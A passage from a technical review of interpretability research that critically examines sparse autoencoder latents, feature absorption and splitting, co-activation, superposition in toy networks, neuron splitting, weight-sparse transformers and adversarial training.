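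These latents were far from random, though. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that point, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Training could also freely change the encoder, which determines when each latent is active. The high ratings are therefore weak evidence that random detectors are easy to describe.

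Fixing the encoder's directions at random values is a more direct test of this. The autoencoder could then learn only its decoder and a threshold for each latent. About 30% of its latents had descriptions that were more than 70% accurate, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. In one design, the share of variance explained fell from 85% to 60%, and completely fixing the decoder instead lowered it to 58%. A fixed decoder also scored lower on changing one fact about a city without changing others, at 0.57 to 0.62 compared with 0.72 to 0.74.

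The test that used the best single latent barely distinguished random encoders from trained ones. At one sparsity level, random encoders reached 65% accuracy and trained ones 70%. The best latent for each concept is chosen from 73,728, and some will match a concept by chance. A high score is therefore much weaker evidence of a learned detector than a good result for a latent that researchers chose in advance.

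Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the feature directions, almost all for the most common features. The fourth recovered 43%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so a dictionary can rebuild activations fairly well even when it lacks most of the true features.

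### How training can make latents exclusive

Suppose one concept, the child, occurs only with another, the parent, as every mention of a dachshund is also a mention of a dog. Let p₁₁ be the share of inputs with both concepts and p₁₀ the share with only the parent. The two features have perpendicular directions of length 1, and each has the value 1 when present.

An autoencoder could give each concept its own latent, so that both latents are active on dachshunds. Alternatively, the child latent's direction can include a fraction d of the parent's direction. When both concepts are present, the child latent then supplies part of the parent feature, and the parent latent needs a value of only 1 − d. The reconstruction is perfect for any d from 0 to 1, but the average total of the latents' values, which training penalises, is

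p₁₁(2 − d) + p₁₀.

If p₁₁ and p₁₀ are both 0.1, this total falls from 0.3 at d = 0 to 0.2 at d = 1. At d = 1, the parent latent is inactive whenever the child is present, which researchers call absorption.

The "dog" latent now detects only dogs that aren't dachshunds. Its precision for dogs is still 100%, but its recall has fallen to 50%. The two concepts have a correlation of +0.67, but their latents are never active together and have a correlation of −0.11. Someone who looked only at the latents would conclude that the concepts exclude each other, even though every dachshund is a dog.

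The formula leaves out one complication, which is that the child's direction becomes longer as d increases. Templeton and colleagues multiply each latent's value by the length of its direction before penalising it, so that the autoencoder can't lower the penalty just by using longer directions. The penalty in the example then becomes

p₁₁(1 − d + √(1 + d²)) + p₁₀,

which falls from 0.30 to 0.24. Absorption saves less, but still lowers the penalty. Designs that limit the number of active latents create a similar pressure, since absorption leaves one latent active instead of two. If the child sometimes occurred without the parent, however, its latent would wrongly add the parent to the reconstruction, and the parent latent couldn't subtract it. This error would work against absorption.

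Training can also divide a concept among several latents, each covering some of its contexts. Researchers call this feature splitting. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that was active only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Two other latents were active on apostrophes in contexts such as "we'll" and "don't". The Arabic-script latent that missed the prefix for "the" may be another case. Shi and colleagues note that an autoencoder can split a feature this way and still score well on common evaluations.

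### Latents that are active together

The latents in a dictionary can't all exclude one another if many are active at once. In one of the dictionaries that Fereidouni and colleagues used, an average of 116 latents out of about 16,000 were active at a time, or roughly 6,700 active pairs. Independent latents with equal rates would produce about the same number. Even if exactly 116 latents had to be active on every token, the average correlation between two equally active latents would be only about −0.00006. Any strong exclusivity must therefore be between particular pairs of latents.

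Counting pairs of latents that are never active together would also overstate exclusivity, because many latents in large dictionaries are almost never active. In the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 65% of the 34 million latents were inactive on every token in a sample of 10 million, so they could not overlap with any other latent in that sample.

At the other extreme, some latents are active so often that they almost certainly overlap with many others. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents active on more than 10% of tokens. To test whether these were accidents of training the autoencoder, they removed the subspace spanned by such latents from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new autoencoder on the result. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace of an equally large set of sparser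 latents, the new autoencoder still learned dense latents, so these seem to reflect something in the model.

Dense latents often came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's value can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to cover both halves of a line, and usually at most one of them is active. Two latents can exclude each other in this way even when the line represents a single quantity. Some dense latents, for example, tracked how far a token was from the start of its sentence or paragraph.

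Other dense latents seemed to represent no fixed concept. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues amplified one latent of a pair at a time and used a language model to determine which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. The result was inconclusive in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same context, but in 53–80% when they came from other contexts. The latents may therefore mark whichever topic is current, although they could also represent an abstract property that is hard to describe.

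Sparser latents can be active together too. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, linked latents in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B if their values correlated above 0.9 across the tokens of a prompt. They discarded latents active on more than 1% of tokens in general text. The remaining links formed groups for countries, words and relations such as "capital city". Suppressing the group for China and amplifying the one for Nigeria made the model answer "English" when asked about China's language. Such changes of country succeeded 96% of the time on average, but changes of verb only 48%.

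If two latents in one layer are linked to the same latent in the next, their correlation must be at least 0.62, so they can't be exclusive in that prompt. But the residual stream carries information from layer to layer, so a group may contain the same concept many times instead of several concepts. The prompts were also short, and any two latents active only on the token "China" correlate perfectly within the prompt, even if they respond to different things elsewhere. The latents' descriptions often didn't fit their groups. None of the descriptions for groups from prompts about Spain mentioned Spain, and some groups for "beautiful" included latents described as about Scotland.

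### Co-activation within one layer

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for groups of latents within one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They took the top three latents for each of three subjects (colours, days of the week and temperature) and compared five ways to group the nine latents by subject. The cosine between decoder directions and the ordinary correlation between the latents' values both failed. The best results came from the probability that one latent is active given that another is, and from the couplings in an Ising model.

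The Ising model gives each latent its own tendency to be active and each pair a coupling J, which measures their association after accounting for all the others. With only two latents,

J = ¼ ln(p₁₁p₀₀ / (p₁₀p₀₁)),

where p₁₁ is the share of tokens on which both are active, p₀₀ the share on which neither is, and p₁₀ and p₀₁ the shares on which only one is. J is 0 for independent latents and becomes more negative as they coincide less often. If two latents are each active on 0.1% of tokens and coincide a tenth as often as chance predicts, J is −0.58 but their correlation is only −0.0009. Ordinary correlation may therefore miss exclusivity between rare latents even when there is enough data to detect it.

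Latents that each cover a separate part of a subject should have negative couplings, and latents that represent it jointly should have positive ones. Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of the two, with several latents covering overlapping parts. Conditional probabilities can't be negative, so they could group the latents only if latents for the same subject were active together more often than latents for different subjects. This co-activation is direct evidence against the idea that latents generally exclude one another, though it comes from only nine latents, which the researchers selected using labels.

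A latent for years can exclude some latents and co-occur with others. Most of the autoencoders learned some latents that were active for years with a particular last digit, and others that carried information about the decade. A latent for years ending in 7 would rarely be active with one for years ending in 8, but it would have to be active with a latent for the 1980s whenever the year was 1987.

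Without using labels, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and a new group for uncertainty in scientific measurements. The researchers still call it a workaround because latents with mixed selectivity blur the groups.

### Days of the week as one feature

Several latents that cover one subject may be separate features or parts of a single one. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition to distinguish these cases. A feature with several dimensions is separable if its coordinates can be shifted and rotated so that they divide into two statistically independent parts. Latitude and longitude might be an example. The feature is a mixture if its coordinates can be shifted and rotated so that they divide into two parts that don't occur together, as breeds of dog would be if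 each had its own direction. It is irreducible if neither division is possible.

Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close the activations come. For a feature in a plane, they found the lowest mutual information between its two coordinates over all rotations, and the largest share of its active inputs that lie close to a single line. An irreducible feature should score high on the first measure and low on the second. They grouped latents with similar decoder directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week formed a circle in the correct order, and the two measures suggested that GPT-2's circle was irreducible.

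The test does not indicate that the days are a mixture, even though a single token names only one day. The days lie on a circle, and a line can pass through at most two of the seven points, or 29%. If the days had seven perpendicular directions instead, they would be just as exclusive, but a flat surface could pass through six of the seven points, or 86%, and the test would indicate a mixture.

The circle could therefore also be seven one-dimensional features that share a plane because they exclude one another, like the pentagon in the 2022 toy networks. Engels and colleagues accept that any multi-dimensional feature can be written as a sum of one-dimensional ones, so the activations alone don't show whether the circle is one feature or seven. The circle could also come from how often the words appear together, as the circle of months did in Prieto and colleagues' word networks.

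Engels and colleagues base their case partly on interventions, which suggest that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to add days and months. They also report that the circle for days represents time as continuous. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved Llama's activations from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly. Separate features for the two days might produce the same result, because a point halfway between them would partly activate both.

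Some of the disagreement was over whether to call such circles non-linear, a debate that began with an earlier version of the paper. Engels and colleagues now call them linear in that they lie in a flat subspace, and non-linear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension.

The sparsity penalty encourages an autoencoder to divide such a circle among mutually exclusive latents, whatever the circle represents. Suppose the seven days lie on a circle of radius 1. Four latents, one for each direction along two perpendicular axes, could reconstruct all seven days, but their values would add up to 1.27 on average, compared with 1 if each day had its own latent.

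### Exclusive groups of features

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* argues that superposition depends more on mutual exclusiveness than on sparsity. It points to variables that can take only one value at a time. If the previous word is "the", it can't be any other word, and if the subject of a sentence is Alice, it can't be Bob. The possible values of one variable can therefore have overlapping directions. Different variables have values at the same time, so their directions should be perpendicular.

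The paper tests this with a toy network that compresses two groups of 20 features into 12 dimensions. In each group, one randomly chosen feature is active 75% of the time, and otherwise none is. After training, the features' directions overlapped within each group but were perpendicular between groups. Each group used only five dimensions, and the network left 5.9% of the variance unexplained.

The experiment is good evidence that exclusivity affects which features share dimensions. Any two features from different groups were both active on only 0.14% of inputs, yet the network still kept the groups apart. But every feature was also sparse, with an activity rate of 3.75%, so the experiment doesn't show that exclusivity has this effect without sparsity. A clearer test would use common but mutually exclusive features, such as three that each occur on 30% of inputs. Strict exclusivity also isn't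 necessary for sharing, since independent sparse features shared dimensions in the 2022 networks.

For trained models, where the true features are unknown, the paper rotates the residual stream and divides the new coordinates into blocks. It then adjusts the rotation to bring each activation as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within each block. When a block contains just one group of mutually exclusive features, its points lie along a few lines and have close neighbours. The points spread out if the block mixes groups, because features from different groups can be active together. The method merges two blocks if their mutual information remains high.

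The paper evaluates the blocks on five pieces of information that GPT-2 small is known to use, such as the identity of the previous token. For each piece, it replaces the values of one block at a time with those from an input in which that information differs, and measures how much the output changes. The Gini coefficient, which measures how unequal these changes are, is close to 1 if one block accounts for nearly all the change and 0 if every block has the same effect.

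| Way of dividing GPT-2's residual stream | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Learned blocks | 0.71 |
| Clusters of autoencoder latents | 0.56 |
| PCA directions, largest or smallest variance in the smallest block | 0.38 or 0.32 |
| The model's own coordinates | 0.21 |
| Randomly rotated coordinates | 0.21 |

Blocks of the model's own coordinates did no better than blocks of randomly rotated ones, which is further evidence that residual coordinates generally have no special meaning. The learned blocks did much better, but this doesn't show that the features inside them exclude one another. The paper also explains the method as a way to make blocks as independent as possible, which it could do even if the features within a block often occurred together.

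### Regions instead of directions

Another method makes exclusivity part of the description itself. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B into up to 32,000 regions. Each region k has a centre μₖ and a matrix Wₖ of ten directions along which activations vary around the centre:

h ≈ μₖ + Wₖz.

Here z gives the position along each direction. The method calculates the probability that an activation belongs to each region. These probabilities add up to 1, so an activation can't fully belong to two regions.

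Some regions covered a broad theme, such as films, and their directions separated genres. Others covered a single word, such as "National", and their directions separated its uses. Moving activations towards a region's centre usually steered the models better than using autoencoder latents did. On average, 75% of the latents active on an input weren't directly interpretable from its context.

This method assumes that regions exclude one another, so its success isn't evidence that concepts do. The assumption fits alternatives such as different words at one position, but a French contract is both French and legal. The method could give French legal text its own region, or represent one property by the region and the other by a position within it. Giving each combination of 100 languages and 100 subjects its own region would take 10,000 regions. A dictionary could represent the same combinations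 with 200 latents if a language latent and a subject latent could be active together.

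## Training experiments that make dimensions more or less specific

Studies of trained networks can't easily separate the possible causes of selectivity. In the Pythia models, for example, contexts may have their own neurons because they coincide with many other features or because they are common. To test a cause, researchers have to change the data, the training or the architecture and measure how selective the resulting dimensions are.

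### Holding several items at once

If concepts can share a dimension safely only when they rarely occur together, a network that has to represent many concepts at once should learn more selective dimensions. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) found evidence for this in the short-term memory networks mentioned earlier, which had to hold several words at once. The more the words blended together, the more units became selective for single letters or words.

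The "catastrophe" in the title is the ambiguity that arises when patterns are added together. Suppose four units represent "cat" as (1, 1, 0, 0), "dog" as (0, 0, 1, 1), "car" as (1, 0, 1, 0) and "bus" as (0, 1, 0, 1). Cat plus dog is (1, 1, 1, 1), and so is car plus bus. If each word had its own unit, the two sums would differ.

Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*, compared networks that learned lists of words with networks that learned one word at a time. Each word combined one of ten first letters, one of ten vowels and one of ten last letters, giving 1,000 possible words. The networks had 200 hidden units and trained on either 30 or 300 of these. Those trained on lists were given up to nine words and then reproduced them in order.

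The researchers scored each unit's selectivity for a letter as the unit's lowest value on words containing the letter minus its highest value on words without it. A positive score means some threshold gives 100% precision and 100% recall across all 1,000 words.

| Training | Words in vocabulary | Training trials | Recall of new words | Units scoring above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 30 | 1 million | 81% | 0 |
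| One word at a time | 300 | 1 million | 100% | 0 |
| Lists | 30 | 3 million | Very poor | 0 |
| Lists | 300 | 15 million | Nearly as good as for familiar words | 14 |

Over five repetitions, the last condition produced an average of 12.4 such units, and the others produced none. Each of these units was selective for one letter, but several could be active at once. For example, the units for "k", "o" and "n" all had to be active on the word "kon". Most of the other hidden units still responded to mixtures of letters.

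The network trained on lists from the small vocabulary developed no selective units, so holding several words at once was not enough to produce them. Thirty words allow about 430 million lists of six, while 300 words allow about 690 trillion. Bowers and colleagues suggest that the network with the small vocabulary resolved ambiguous blends by favouring words it was trained on, which would explain why it failed on new ones. With 300 words, too many lists of trained words would fit the same blend for this to work.

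The network with selective units also trained the longest, so long training could be the cause. To test this, the researchers made the one-word task harder by shrinking the hidden layer. With ten units, the network needed 10 million trials and still learned no selective units, but ten units are too few for each of the 30 letters to have its own. The versions with 50 and 100 units had enough units but trained for at most 200,000 trials. Training the original 200-unit network on single words for 15 million trials would be a better control.

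These results only partly fit the theory. The theory concerns which directions overlap, and 200 units are enough to give 30 letters perpendicular directions, whose sums are unambiguous, without making any unit selective. However, recalling nine words in order requires storing which letters were in each word, or 270 combinations of letter and position, so the networks may have had too few units. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 2014 networks learned selective units even when order didn't matter. Selectivity may also have arisen because each unit's value had to lie between 0 and 1, so the contributions of several letters to one unit could not simply add up.

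A unit's selectivity also poorly predicted its importance to the network. Removing a selective unit made the network fail on about 25% of the words containing the letter it was selective for, and almost none of the others. Two units were selective for "i". Removing the one that scored 0.99 had no effect, while removing the one that scored 0.42 made the network fail on every word with an "i".

Elhage and colleagues saw a related change in a version of their 2022 toy model with ReLU neurons in the compressed layer. The network had ten features and five neurons. As the features became rarer, the neurons went from monosemantic to polysemantic. When each feature was active on at most 4% of inputs, it corresponded to a pair of neurons, and five neurons have exactly ten pairs. The change is in the direction the theory predicts, but making independent features rarer also makes them coincide less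 often, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of rarity from that of co-occurrence.

In sparse autoencoders, co-occurrence can favor merging features, whereas in the memory task it favored keeping them apart. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that latents become polysemantic when features often occur together, whether or not the features are correlated. The penalty on activity explains why. If two features have perpendicular directions and a latent each, the latents' values add up to 2 when both features are present. A single latent pointing halfway between them needs a value of only 1.41. Using it lowers total activity by 0.59 whenever the features coincide, or by 0.59q on average, where q is how often that happens. Two independent features that are each present half of the time coincide on 25% of inputs, so merging them lowers average activity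 more than merging two perfectly correlated features present on 1%.

### Polysemantic neurons despite spare width

A shortage of neurons is the usual explanation for polysemanticity, but Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, obtained polysemantic neurons in networks with enough neurons for every feature. *Incidental polysemanticity*, an earlier report on the same work, describes a network that resembles the 2022 toy model but has at least as many hidden neurons as features. Each input contains exactly one feature. If wᵢ lists the weights between feature i and the neurons, training minimises

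Σᵢ [(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)² + λ‖wᵢ‖₁],

where ‖wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The first term is smallest when each feature's weights have length 1. The second penalises positive overlap between features, and the third penalises activity in the hidden layer.

The third term leads each feature to be represented by a single neuron. The first term makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the third shrinks all weights at the same rate, regardless of size. Large weights therefore grow and small ones vanish, until usually only the initially largest weight is left.

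With m neurons, two features have a 1/m chance of starting with their largest weights on the same neuron. If those weights have the same sign, the overlap is positive, and the second term pushes at least one feature off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the overlap is negative and ReLU removes it, so both features stay. For n features, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about

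n(n − 1)/2 × 1/(2m) ≈ n²/(4m).

The researchers trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the number of polysemantic neurons followed this formula fairly closely. The formula gives about 64 such neurons at the smallest width and 4 at the largest. A network would need more than 16,000 neurons to bring the expected number below one.

Rotated features can't explain these results. Lecomte says in a reply to a comment that the penalty was strong enough to line the features up completely with the neurons. The polysemantic neurons didn't reduce accuracy, because the training data never contained two features at once. One commenter predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features often occurred together. The researchers agreed that this should be tested, but argued that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. The experiment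 shows that a neuron that comes to represent several features by accident can keep doing so if those features never occur together. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary networks, which seldom have such a penalty on activity.

Random noise during training may have a similar effect. Lecomte and colleagues list neural noise as another cause of incidental polysemanticity. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes Marshall and Kirchner's hypothesis about dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. A network can protect a feature from dropout by storing copies of it on several neurons, and those neurons may then have to represent other features too.

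If a neuron comes to represent several features by accident, further training might separate them. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests copying the neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to the incoming ones and continuing to train. Each copy might then come to represent one of the features. The paper doesn't test this.

### Splitting neurons without adding weights

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, tested another way of splitting neurons. They divided each neuron's incoming weights among two or more sub-neurons, so that no two of them shared an input. The sub-neurons also needed outgoing weights, so the researchers removed the smallest weights elsewhere to keep the total number of nonzero weights fixed, then continued training.

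In one task, the network had to decide whether its inputs satisfied at least one of eight clauses. Each clause required four particular inputs to be on, and no input belonged to more than one clause. All the networks in the table had the same number of nonzero weights.

| Network | Neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 78.7% |
| Split at random | 16 | 88.7% |
| Split with each clause's inputs kept together | 16 | 99.4% |

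A neuron can detect a clause if it has positive weights for all four inputs and a negative constant that keeps it inactive unless all four are on. This pattern was clear for only four of the eight clauses in the original network, but for all eight after the researchers doubled the number of neurons.

Random splitting is a better test of whether separating features helps than splitting by clause, where the researchers give the network part of the answer by deciding which inputs stay together. If each input goes to either half of a neuron at random, the eight inputs of two clauses all end up in the same half with probability 2 × (½)⁸, or 1 in 128, so few sub-neurons can detect both clauses. But the four inputs of a single clause stay together only 1 time in 8. With eight original neurons, there is about a one-in-three chance that no sub-neuron receives all the inputs of a given clause, which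 may be why random splitting helped less.

Kong and colleagues also measured specificity by feature capacity, which is the dimensionality score from the 2022 toy models summed over the features, and by the average cosine between the neurons' weights. Splitting raised capacity and lowered the cosine in nearly every setting. But part of the fall in the cosine is automatic. If every input contributes equally to the inner product of two neurons, randomly splitting each neuron into two sub-neurons halves the expected cosine between a sub-neuron of one and a sub-neuron of the other, before any further training. The clause patterns are therefore better evidence that neurons became selective.

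The benefit doesn't seem to come from width alone, because networks with as many sub-neurons and nonzero weights generally did worse when their sub-neurons shared inputs. The gains were largest when there were few neurons relative to the number of clauses, as expected if a shortage of neurons limits performance, but they levelled off above about 16 clauses in networks that began with eight neurons.

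Splitting also raised accuracy in image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a network with 32 neurons split into four parts each was as accurate as an unsplit network with 1.2 times as many nonzero weights. Random splits did about as well as splits based on the network's weights, perhaps because the weight-based splits didn't match the true features. The researchers measured cosines in these classifiers but didn't test what individual neurons responded to. Splitting produces more activations to compute and needs hardware that handles sparse weights efficiently. The networks were small, and none was a transformer.

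### Sparse activity and sparse weights in language models

Another approach discourages neurons from being strongly active together. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained language models with an activation function based on softmax to keep activity sparse, according to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, so raising one share lowers the others. This method doesn't guarantee that any neuron is selective, because the same neuron could still be the most active one for two concepts, and the network could keep other information in small values that a later layer enlarges.

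Gao and colleagues instead limited the connections between dimensions. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also mildly limited activity, allowing 1 in 4 values at each measured location to be nonzero, so sparse weights may not explain every effect.

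Limiting the number of nonzero weights gives the residual stream preferred axes, because rotating the stream would require more nonzero weights than the limit allows. Each neuron can also take input from only a few coordinates, so a concept spread over hundreds of them would be hard for a neuron to use.

The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of dimensions that could do the task while all others were held at their average values, then counted the connections in the resulting circuit. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit's dimensions severely harmed performance on its task.

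The circuit for quotation marks used two MLP neurons. One was positive on both single and double opening marks, so it detected quotation marks in general. The other was positive on double marks and negative on single ones. An opening mark can't be both single and double, so these two concepts can share a dimension by using opposite signs. Both neurons were active on every opening mark, so the neurons were not mutually exclusive.

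The dimensions in a small circuit aren't necessarily monosemantic. The two neurons and two attention dimensions in this circuit had 41 connections, but the task used only 9, and the others may serve different purposes. When the researchers checked the circuit's dimensions on the full training data, some responded to a single concept but others didn't. The researchers had also picked the three circuits they studied in detail partly because these seemed simple.

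In another circuit, a single residual coordinate represented how deeply lists were nested. The model computed it by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, so its value also fell as a list grew longer and didn't reliably indicate depth alone. The researchers used this effect of length to make the model close long nested lists incorrectly, and the same method worked on dense models of similar ability.

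*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. This supports the view that connections became simpler, but a weight can have a clear role in connecting two neurons even if each neuron also responds to something else.

According to Gao and colleagues, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Making a model of fixed size sparser also worsened its predictions. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights improved predictions and shrank circuits. Kong and colleagues similarly found that extra neurons helped when the number of weights was fixed. But keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. In harder tasks,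 concepts were still spread over several dimensions that also had other functions.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training trains a network on inputs with small changes chosen to increase its error. Overlapping directions can make a network more sensitive to such changes. If the reading of one feature also picks up 100 others with an overlap of 0.2 each, a change of a given length can shift it up to √(1 + 100 × 0.2²) ≈ 2.2 times as much as without overlap. Adversarial training might therefore reduce superposition.

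Gorton and Lewis (2025) reported such a reduction, according to Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, who reproduced it in toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Half of the training loss came from altered inputs. The measure of superposition was

Φ = ‖W‖²/20,

where ‖W‖² is the sum of all the squared weights. Adversarial training lowered Φ at all four levels of sparsity in the main experiments, where each feature was active on between 10% and 22% of inputs. It also left more features with weights of almost zero length, which Elimadi counted as dropped.

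To find out which features the network dropped, Elimadi multiplied 30 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. With adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity. With ordinary training, it dropped none at the two sparsest levels. But the design makes this result likely. An attack could change an input by up to 10% of the average input length. When features were active 10% of the time, this was about five times the value of an active weak feature, so an attack could swamp any of them. Dropping all 70 also added little error, since they accounted for only about 0.3% of the total squared feature values.

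The choice of measure can affect whether adversarial training appears to reduce superposition. Φ equals the number of features per dimension if every stored feature has length 1, but it falls when features get shorter, even if the network still stores all of them. For example, 40 features in 20 dimensions give a Φ of 2 at length 1 and 1.28 at length 0.8. Elimadi's count can be too high, because it includes any feature longer than 0.01, even one too short for the network to reconstruct, and counts two features as separate even if they share the same direction. Shi and colleagues propose counting the features per dimension that a chosen decoder can recover to a stated accuracy. This avoids these problems, but the result depends on the decoder and the data.

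Elimadi also added up each feature's overlaps with the others. In the adversarially trained networks, the sums for the features that remained were close to −1, which Elimadi interprets as a sign of antipodal pairs, where two features share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. But the overlaps also add up to −1 for features arranged in a triangle or pentagon, so the sum alone doesn't show that the features form antipodal pairs.

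The effect on the number of features was consistent only at some levels of sparsity. Elimadi left out levels at which each feature was active on at least 30% of inputs, because both kinds of training dropped most features. Elimadi also left out levels at which each feature was active on 2% of inputs or fewer, because both kinds kept all of them. Many concepts in text occur in fewer than 2% of inputs, so the experiment gives little reason to expect adversarial training to reduce the number of features in a language model. Storing fewer features also need not make single dimensions more selective. The toy network's compressed layer has no preferred axes, so its 20 coordinates can mix features even when the network stores few of them.
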